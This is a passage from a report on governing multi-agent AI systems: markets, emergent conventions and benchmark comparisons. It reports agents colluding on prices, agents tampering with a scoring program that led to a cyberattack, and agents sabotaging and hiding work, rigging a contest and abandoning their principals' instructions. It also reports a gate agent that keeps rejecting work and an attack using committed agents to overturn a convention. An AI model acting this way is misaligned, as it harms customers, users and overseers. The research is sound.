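Most of the penalties did worse than communication alone. Agents had little reason to pay to punish a cheat when everyone else would share the benefit. Contracts discouraged trade. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 under communication alone, and still broke 21 percent of the contracts that fell due. Mediation worked by making cheating impossible, which is regimentation rather than an incentive. The purchasing firm could do something similar by holding a payment until the goods arrive.

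The reputation score reacted slowly. After each trade, the new score was 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had delivered. Scores started at 1, so an agent that cheated in its first five trades would still have a score of 0.59. Under every arrangement, agents also saw their own history with each partner, so the public score may have added little information.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement once, with one model, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. They also tried six sets of instructions for hostile agents in the market with mediation. The most harmful set lowered the score by 13 percent and another raised it by 14 percent, though some of that variation may be chance.

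Reputation and deposits depend on identifying each agent. An owner could abandon an agent with a bad record and start a copy under a new name. To discourage this, the firm could attach the record to the owner or require a new deposit for each copy.

### What a price means to an agent that owns nothing

If an agent keeps none of its earnings, prices and fines can influence it only through its training, its prompt or a hard budget.

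Training can shape how a model trades even if nobody tells it to seek profit. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares language-model sellers with human sellers in an earlier experiment, where sellers knew better than buyers which service the buyers needed. In a competitive market where buyers could not verify what they had received, models with no stated objective earned 2.04 points per period, against 2.36 for people. When buyers could verify it, the models earned 0.69 and people 1.96. The models resembled people only in the first case, so an operator can't rely on training alone to give them the usual commercial motives.

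Designers can state an agent's motive directly in its prompt. Ng and Shen told every agent that its only goal was to maximise its own utility. An agent with that goal may also look for profitable loopholes.

Instructions may also matter less than the model's ability. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a sale or, after accounting for the seller's asking price, on the final price.

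The choice of model affected prices. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some participants the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so those with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

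A hard budget limits an agent's spending whatever its motives, because software blocks any purchase the budget can't cover. An agent with 5 dollars for credit reports can buy no more than 35 at 14 cents each. But the limit gives it no reason to choose the 35 most useful reports, so the firm still needs to instruct or train it to spend well.

### Do agents compare offers?

Competition can lower prices only if buyers compare them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a certain dish and live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal's average price was $20, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 if the purchase met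 every requirement and lost $18 if it didn't.

When the software picked the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. In one market, going from 3 to 100 results reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

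All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Sellers in such a market would gain more by replying sooner than by cutting prices. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The purchasing firm can reduce the problem by collecting all bids before showing any to the agent that chooses.

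Prices can also be less informative in a market of agents than in a human market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers and trade when two offers match. Prices converged less well on the level at which supply equals demand in the agents' markets than in human markets. An operator should therefore check whether the price of a resource follows its scarcity before using that price to allocate the resource.

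### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of whether agents compete on price. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they could buy wholesale for 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

The agents began to collude in the first round when they had a private channel, with one writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

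A public board can sustain high prices because it lets sellers respond to any cut. Suppose three sellers charge 14 and split sales of 120 units equally, so each earns 160 a round. If one cuts its price to 13 and takes all the sales, it earns 360 in that round. If the others match the cut from the next round on, each seller earns 120 a round. The seller that cut its price first gains 200 in one round but then earns 40 less per round than before, which cancels the gain after five more rounds.

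With eight sellers, the same cut would earn the seller 300 immediately and then cost it only 15 a round, so the losses would take 20 rounds to cancel the gain. More sellers should therefore make collusion harder to sustain, but Anthropic describes collusion in a game with as many as eight. This may be because agents running on similar models tend to make the same choices. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since perfect competition would also make them equal, at 10. The margin above 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not give it for the game without direct channels.

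The result means that an operator can't rely on the market alone to control agents that set prices. Banning private messages is not enough if the agents can see each other's prices, as the two-firm market study in the section on prescriptive governance also found. The purchasing firm could keep bids sealed, set a maximum price, invite agents that run on different models, and compare the winning bids with prices outside the market. Someone outside the market has to write and enforce these rules.

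### Proposals for agent economies

Some researchers want to design whole economies for agents before unplanned ones take hold. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect that agents will otherwise form a vast market closely connected to the human economy. They warn that a failure in this market could spread faster than people can react, and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents, exchanged for ordinary money under some human oversight, could slow the spread.

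Their proposal for fairness draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of the agents' currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The outcome is fair if no user would prefer another's resources and leftover money to their own. *Project Deal* shows a difficulty with this proposal. Its participants also had equal budgets, but those with a stronger model got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively.

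*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that designers should look beyond auctions and other institutions made for people, because agents can do things that people can't, such as copy a skill exactly. In a simulation, 16 agents and 16 copies of their planning skills completed 64 tasks under three sets of rules. One set treated each copy as a new supplier that kept its own earnings, another as a licensed skill whose original owner collected the payment, and the third as a successor that shared its source's obligations but not its balance. The technical record of the work was identical each time, but the people or programs with a claim to payment differed.

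If the purchasing firm copied its cheapest agent, it would likewise have to decide whether the copy gets its own budget and whether the copy is responsible for the original's unfinished orders. The simulation shows that software can run all three sets of rules, but it did not test which gives better incentives. Every task succeeded, so no one had to answer for a failure.

*Governing AI Economic Agency* (Donnat, 2026) focuses on the boundary between agents and the human economy, which it divides into six gates: legal status, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. An agent's access through each gate would depend on its capabilities. For example, an agent that can create and direct other agents could make ordinary payments but would need a human's approval to borrow money or buy shares.

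Donnat considers the gates together because two changes that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. A firm might remove its trading agent's limits while the law still requires a human to sign each contract. If regulators later let agents sign contracts themselves, nothing would stop that agent from quickly taking on large debts. The scheme relies on accurate information about each agent, and Donnat treats misrepresentation by agents as an unsolved problem. None of the three proposals comes with evidence that a designed economy outperforms an unplanned one.

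### Whether good rules are enough

*Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026) treats AI safety as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules and incentives that lead self-interested agents to a good collective result. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that when contracts can't distinguish all the future circumstances that matter, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. They argue for prosocial agents, which also give weight to the welfare of others.

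Suppose a purchasing agent can spend 10 dollars of its budget checking a supplier, which saves the firm an average of 30 dollars in failed deliveries. If the firm can't tell whether the agent made the check, or whether a late delivery was anyone's fault, it can't write a contract that rewards checking. An agent that cares only about its own balance skips the check, and the two together are 20 dollars worse off. An agent that gives the firm's savings a weight of *w* makes the check if 30*w* is greater than 10, which means *w* must be above one third.

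The proof shows that a loss exists but does not establish its size, and better monitoring could reduce it. Using prosocial agents also requires a way to produce them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas, and notes that prosocial prompts or training can help only where providers and users choose to deploy them. *CoopEval* (2026) adds that such methods may not withstand real incentives or growing capabilities. A firm can choose how its own agents behave but has to rely on rules to govern agents owned by others.

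It also matters whose welfare the agents consider. In the pricing game, a seller that gave weight to the other sellers' profits would have even more reason to keep prices high, at the customers' expense. In the procurement auction, the second agent helps the winner by bidding 90 cents, which costs the firm money.

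## Emergent governance, with conventions that form through interaction

Rules, votes and prices leave many small matters open. The purchasing agents might record a slow delivery as "late" or "overdue". Nobody has to choose the label for them, because each agent does better by using the same one as the others, and one label can spread until all twelve use it. Darius and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be explained by any part alone. Under emergent governance, the group's rules arise this way, through repeated encounters, imitation, informal punishment, and traces that agents leave in a shared workspace.

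### A naming game worked by hand

Researchers study conventions with the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to use the same name for something. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. When two agents meet, the speaker picks a name at random from its list. If the name is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its own list. If the hearer already knows the name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.

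Suppose four purchasing agents start with the labels in the first row.

| Meeting | Label spoken | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | late | late | overdue | overdue |
| A speaks to C | late | late | late | both | overdue |
| C speaks to B | late | late | late | late | overdue |
| D speaks to A | overdue | both | late | late | overdue |
| B speaks to D | late | both | late | late | both |
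| A speaks to D | late | late | late | late | late |

The two labels began equally common, and chance determined which one prevailed. In the second meeting, C knew both labels and could just as easily have said "overdue". B would then have added "overdue" to its list, making the labels equally common again. Once all four lists contain only "late", no later meeting can change them.

A stubborn agent can get A to drop "late". Suppose the firm replaces D with an agent that always says "overdue" and never changes its list. If the new agent speaks to A twice in a row, A first learns "overdue" and then drops "late". But if B or C speaks to A in between, A goes back to "late".

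In a larger group, the result depends on how many agents use each label. In a group of 24, two agents might be committed to "overdue" while 21 use "late" and one knows both labels. If either partner is equally likely to speak, the agent that knows both has a three-in-four chance of adopting its partner's label, whichever label that is. Because it meets users of "late" far more often, it is about ten times as likely to return to "late" as to switch to "overdue". With six committed agents, 17 users of "late" and one agent that knows both, the ratio falls below three. If the six win over six more, users of "overdue" outnumber users of "late" by 12 to 11, and each further convert makes the next one more likely.

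A committed minority can convert the whole group once it passes a certain size, but has little effect below that size. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites thresholds of 10 to 40 percent in theoretical models and 25 percent in an experiment with people.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran the game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each meeting, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group.

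All four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them by the fifteenth round (rounds scale with group size). Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

The agents largely imitated their partners. Ashery and colleagues report that in a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4 percent of the time if they matched in their first meeting and switched 97.3 percent of the time if they didn't.

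The same version shows how a group can acquire a bias that its members did not start with. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically neutral, but 56.3 percent in their third. The difference came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 percent of cases. With the letters reversed, it chose Q in only 45 percent. As M became more common, agents who chose it matched more often, which reinforced the choice.

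The experimenters then gave every agent a memory of agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. An operator therefore can't rely on the 25 percent threshold found among people.

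### Interaction or training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models could be reproducing a famous experiment from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters cite the tipping points and the group biases that arose among initially neutral agents, neither of which follows simply from knowing that players of the game tend to agree.

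Shared leanings and interaction both played a role in a later test. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, and conventions formed with ten of them. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and most groups agreed quickly because their members already preferred the same names. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. List order can't explain the *Science Advances* result, because that experiment shuffled the letters at every meeting.

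If agents agree because of shared training, an operator who replaces the model may also change the convention.

### What the designer still chooses

Emergent conventions form without anyone imposing them, but a designer influences them by choosing how many agents take part, which models they run on, how much they remember and which of them interact. The designer also provides the shared workspace and decides when to stop the process.

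The number of agents affects how predictable the outcome is. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, until it won every run in which the group agreed. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In some cases, the winner was the word that single agents had been less likely to choose.

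*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such an outcome no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs can't lead to a different one. The result is still useful to an operator, because it means that a large group without designed rules can be highly predictable, at least in a simple game. The operator may need to run simulations to find out what the group will do.

The choice of model can change which convention a group adopts. Given the words "her" and "his", Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings. Flint and colleagues used only copies of one model in each group, as did the *Science Advances* experiment, so neither tested groups that mix models.

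Designers have to choose agents' memory and their pattern of contacts together. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games among 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three fixed neighbours. In some networks, short paths linked all the agents. In others, agents formed clusters or were further apart. The paper calls this second group centralised, although these networks have no lead agent.

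| Meetings remembered | Meetings before settling, short paths | Meetings before settling, clusters or long paths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

A group had settled when its number of rival conventions stopped changing much, even if several survived. The clustered groups with long memories settled fastest because each cluster fixed on its own convention. Longer memory left more rival conventions in both kinds of network. Agents that linked different clusters failed to match more often than their neighbours did. If the purchasing agents in two offices dealt mostly with their own office, both labels could survive, and the agents that dealt with both offices would fail to match most often.

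The pattern of contacts also affects security. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few had far more contacts than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35 percent when they occupied the least connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 3 percent when they occupied the best-connected positions. An attacker could therefore overturn a convention by getting enough committed agents into well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or sending it a malicious instruction. The purchasing firm should be most careful about who can replace or instruct the agents that deal with all the others.

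### Traces in a shared workspace

Agents can coordinate without meeting by responding to changes that others have made in their shared surroundings. This is called stigmergy. Ants do it when they follow other ants' scent trails, and software agents can do it with files, tickets or ratings.

Suppose each purchasing agent adds a mark to a supplier's record after an on-time delivery, and agents prefer suppliers with more marks. If the agents together add three marks a day and a tenth of all marks fade daily, the total settles at 30, where three marks fade each day as three are added. If the supplier then stops delivering, the total falls to about 14 within a week, and agents begin to order from other suppliers. Without fading, the 30 marks would remain and agents would keep ordering. Even with fading, marks attract orders and orders earn more marks, so an early favourite can stay ahead of a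 better supplier that few agents have tried.

Agents can coordinate poorly even with a shared workspace, as Cursor found when its agents had equal roles and claimed tasks through a shared file. A shared workspace is more effective when agents can do useful work without waiting for one another.

### A search for software flaws

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents a separate virtual machine, access to a shared forum, and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Nobody assigned specialities, but the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

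The coordinating agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents running on the same model found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere. About half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories. Excluding these flaws reduces the coordinating group's rate to about five per million tokens, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this basis. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 27 million tokens include those used to search outside the core directories.

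Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from the freedom to choose where to look. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so an operator with enough money would find more by using both.

The search was only partly emergent. The division of labour formed by itself, but Anthropic told the agents to review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent, also part of the design, decided which flaws were new and valid. The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so the operator had to decide when to stop the search.

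Agents can organise themselves just as effectively for purposes that nobody approved. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents' joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their work led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### When breaking a convention pays

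In the naming game, an agent that departs from the convention loses points, so the convention needs no outside enforcement. Many governance problems lack this feature. If agents share a limited resource, each may gain by taking more than its share, even though all lose when everyone does.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Without any other way to coordinate, they started programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Requesting more often made sense for a single agent, but because the agents all reasoned the same way, together they blocked the system.

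Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but notes that its success would depend on the model, the prompts and the agents' motives. An operator could also impose a prescriptive rule limiting each agent to one request a minute, which would work whether or not the agents agreed to it.

GovSim, a set of simulations from 2024, tested whether agents could solve a similar problem by talking. The agents shared a resource that regrew, such as the fish in a lake, and could discuss how much to take. Most of the models available then took too much, and the resource collapsed.

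Bin Tareaf tested a related problem in 2026. Four agents each received 20 points a round and chose how much to contribute to a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each agent, so contributing one point gave the group 1.6 points in total but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. If all four contributed everything, each finished the round with 32 points. An agent that kept its 20 points while the others contributed everything finished with 44.

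Contributions rose over ten rounds in seven of the 11 models with enough data, stayed the same in three and fell in one. Among people, they usually fall. Contributing to a pool is a different task from sharing a fish stock, which limits the comparison with GovSim's apparently worse result. The agents' cooperation was also sensitive to trivial changes. In a two-player dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, which makes its cooperation very brittle by the definition used here.

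Informal punishment did not reliably help. In one version of the pool game, an agent could spend a point to take three from another. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered the agents' final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 11 of the 20 points. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. In Ng and Shen's barter market, private sanctions also did worse than communication alone. The purchasing firm should not expect its agents to keep one another in line just because they can penalize each other.

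All the models in Bin Tareaf's study were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may punish more sensibly. Generalising from any one of the tested models is also risky, because average cooperation in the two-player dilemma ranged from 0 to 100 percent across them.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic also tested agents with incompatible goals. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

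With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four categories: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed on a resolution; and no settlement.

Among groups running on Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, so the high share of truces hides some fighting. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative, and that more capable agents can resort to force faster.

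In many of the successful episodes, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in shared files and asked a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

A truce of that kind ends the conflict between the agents but may still fail their principals, because agents can accept an emergent settlement that the people behind them do not want. Two of the three users would not get the program they had asked for, and nobody had authorised the agents to decide between them.

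The purchasing firm could face a milder version of this conflict if one agent had to cut costs and another had to shorten delivery times. Each might keep reversing the other's choice of default supplier. The firm could set a stopping condition in advance. For example, if each agent has reversed the other's change twice, software could freeze the setting and prompt a human to decide which goal comes first.

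### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In each of these experiments, a single organisation ran all the agents. OpenClaw and Moltbook show what can happen in an open population. OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is a free program that lets people run agents on their own devices and connect them to messaging apps. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site for such agents. The agents have many different owners, and no lead agent assigns their work. The simulated towns of Emergence World, by contrast, had a town hall where agents could vote on rules.

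De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. As in human online communities, a small share of agents and posts attracted much of the activity, and interest in a post faded with time. However, upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments in a discussion, unlike in human communities.

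Such patterns don't show that the agents govern themselves. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites research that found specialised roles and emerging norms on Moltbook, but also a success rate of only 6.7 percent on cooperative tasks. Only about 12 percent of the 770,000 registered agents were active during the period studied. Moltbook also had no way at first to verify that a poster was an agent, and critics believe people wrote many of the posts, according to the broadcaster DW.

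Ruan audited the wider OpenClaw network for 64 functions that a society supposedly needs, marking each as present or absent. At most 19 percent (about 12) were present, with a range of 17 to 30 percent under different assumptions. The network had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and Ruan found no working coordination between the parts that existed.

The list of functions comes from the twentieth-century sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, and each of those into four again, which produces the 64. The number follows from the theory rather than from evidence about what agents need. A simple count also gives every function the same weight, although a way to settle disputes is obviously useful in an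 agent network and the value of "kinship and socialization" to software is much less clear.

Ruan also acknowledges the objection that Parsons assumed societies tend towards integration, while some agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. The audit has no comparison, and a score of 19 percent would mean little if an ordinary, well-run internet forum scored 25 percent. Ruan also helped design AgentCity and so has an interest in finding a gap.

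The specific failures Ruan reports are more persuasive than the score. A breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens belonging to agents, and an attack on OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills involved 1,184 malicious skills. Ruan treats both as symptoms of missing institutions. This is plausible for the registry, where a review step could have checked skills before publication, but the breach could have happened to any poorly secured website, however its users were governed.

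Institutions have also become more involved in the network. Moltbook added a test in February 2026 to keep human posters out. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, that same month, and a foundation now develops the program. In March, Meta announced that it was acquiring Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The site is still active under Meta, which can change its rules or remove an agent's account but can't shut down an OpenClaw agent that runs on its owner's computer.

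## Testing the models on the same tasks

Nobody has run Moltbook's agents under a lead agent or a voting system, so we can't tell how much of their disorder comes from lacking either. Controlled comparisons address this problem by giving the same tasks to groups of agents that differ only in their governance.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a lead agent or a majority vote handles its requests better, the purchasing firm should run both groups on the same model, with the same tools and the same token limit. A group that reads and writes ten times as much text may do better for that reason alone. Prompts are harder to keep the same, because a lead agent needs instructions that a voter doesn't, but the firm can at least use the same task description and change only the sentences that explain how the agents are organized.

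The average score then shows which group completes more requests. To test the claim that predictable designs are brittle and adaptive ones are hard to control, the firm also has to measure how much results vary across repeated runs, how much the score drops when conditions change, and how much an operator's intervention changes the results.

Even a single agent's scores can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate professional software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at a task and 0.10 on its third. Another scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Averages over many tasks are steadier, but they still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to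 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The researchers warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

The number of runs the firm needs depends on the difference it wants to detect. If one group completes 80 percent of requests and the other 50 percent, the firm needs about 36 requests per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the second group completes 70 percent, the firm needs about 290 requests per group.

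### Seven historical institutions as agent designs

Fei and colleagues used their four patterns of message flow to build seven agent designs, each modelled on a historical political institution, and compared them with a single agent. They ran all the designs on the same software, with each of three models. The first benchmark, PinchBench, has 23 short tool-use tasks, such as drafting emails and managing a calendar. The table gives average scores in percent.

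| Design | How it works | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han | Fixed line of stages, with a monitor | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | Fixed line of stages | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol | Fixed line of stages | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | One gate that sends work back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
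| US Federal | Five gates that can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | Coordinator with units working in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | One agent proposes, seven vote | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model scored highest with a different design. The gap between the best and worst scores was 57 to 61 percentage points. With MiniMax, the single agent scored worst, and the gap among the seven institutions alone was 45 points.

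On the second benchmark, ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points and the ranking changed. The Tang and Edo designs, which had done best on PinchBench with MiniMax, scored slightly below the single agent with that model. Designs with a fixed sequence of stages scored highest with all three models.

The Qin-Han design was the only one to beat the single agent in all six combinations of model and benchmark, once by just 1.5 points. The voting design did so in two. An operator who doesn't yet know the system's model or tasks might therefore prefer a plain pipeline to a design that scores highest in one column.

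### The gate loop

The Tang design scored 88 percent with MiniMax but 22 percent with Kimi. In this design, a planner drafts a proposal, and a gate either approves it or returns it for revision. Tasks took 5.9 steps on average with MiniMax and 26.7 with Kimi, because Kimi's gate kept rejecting the drafts, up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, Kimi's gate had approved nothing by the 32-step limit. Fei and colleagues call this failure a gate loop.

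The gate rejected 15 drafts in a row in 18 of 23 tasks. If it approved each draft independently with probability *a*, the chance of 15 straight rejections would be (1 − *a*)¹⁵, and *a* would have to be below 2 percent to produce that many failures. The drafts were probably not independent, however. A planner that has misunderstood the gate's requirements is likely to repeat the mistake, so allowing more attempts would raise the cost without improving the result.

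Fei and colleagues propose gate density as a predictor of this risk. It is the number of gates divided by the number of stages, including the final one:

*ρ* = gates / stages.

The Tang design has one gate in six stages, a gate density of 0.17. The US design has five in nine, or 0.56, but it never looped because a rejection there ends the task. It failed instead by discarding work that a revision might have saved. Only these two designs have gates, which is too few to test the measure, but they suggest that what happens after a rejection matters more than the number of gates.

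The loop also explains only one of the Tang design's two poor results. With Gemini, the design took a normal 5.6 steps per task but scored only 27 percent, so something other than the loop caused the low score.

The software has an optional guard that forces an approval after a set number of rejections. This ends the loop by letting through work the gate has just rejected, which may be acceptable for a draft email. For a purchase, the firm would do better to send the order to a human.

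### Other differences between the institutions

The governance specification, which Fei and colleagues describe as the only thing that varied, includes much more than the pattern of messages. The Qin-Han design has five agents, while the Tang and Athenian designs have ten. Only two designs include a monitoring agent. Each agent's prompt also gives it a historical persona, and the Athenian voters have political leanings such as fiscal conservatism. The low scores for voting could therefore come from the personas rather than the vote.

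The designs also used different amounts of computing. With MiniMax, the single agent used 9,000 tokens per task and the Tang design used 92,000, so a fairer baseline would have given the single agent several attempts. The single agent used even fewer tokens with Kimi, but with Gemini it used 241,000 and outscored five of the institutions. With MiniMax and Kimi, it may have stopped before doing much work.

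Each score appears to come from one run. The noise in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If each task were as noisy as in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, their range of 2.2 to 6.0 points on 500 tasks would become about 5 to 13 points on 104 tasks and 10 to 28 points on 23 tasks. The gaps on PinchBench are too large for noise alone to explain, but most of the differences on ClaweBench may be noise.

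### Five architectures on six benchmarks

The scaling study from the first section holds more of these factors fixed. It compares a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups. All the architectures used the same tools and prompts and had matched computing budgets. The study's current version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The figures for groups show the change in success rate relative to a single agent, averaged over models.

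| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
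| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The effects range from +80.8 percent for a centralised group on financial analysis to −70.0 percent for independent agents on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and architectures is close to zero.

The difference may come from how easily each task can be divided, judging by logs from the two extreme cases. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Making an item in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, such as looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. When a lead agent divided this work among three others, only one did anything necessary. The other two researched a recipe that was available instantly and checked an inventory that every agent could see.

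Coordination also uses up the token budget. Each trial had an average of 4,800 tokens, whatever the architecture. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralised group took 27.7, so the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the group about 170. On a task where each step depends on the last, the group has less room to reason in each turn and more handoffs where it can lose information.

The best-supported finding is that groups help less once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. Three newer models, tested on web research after the main analysis, fit this pattern. The best group improved on a single agent by 39 and 41 percent for the two models whose single agents succeeded about a third of the time, but by only 7 percent for GPT-5.2, whose single agent succeeded 45 percent of the time. An operator should therefore measure a single agent's success rate before using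 a group, and measure again when a better model comes out.

The study also fitted an equation to predict success from the model, the task and the coordination between agents. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in results held back from the fitting. A much simpler equation, based only on the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Together, the coordination measures therefore add very little, perhaps because the same architecture helps on one task and hurts on another.

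The study reports that its equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87 percent of held-out configurations. But every time it was applied to the three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid architecture would do best, and a centralised or decentralised group did better. The purchasing firm could use the equation to decide what to test first, but it would still need to run the tests.

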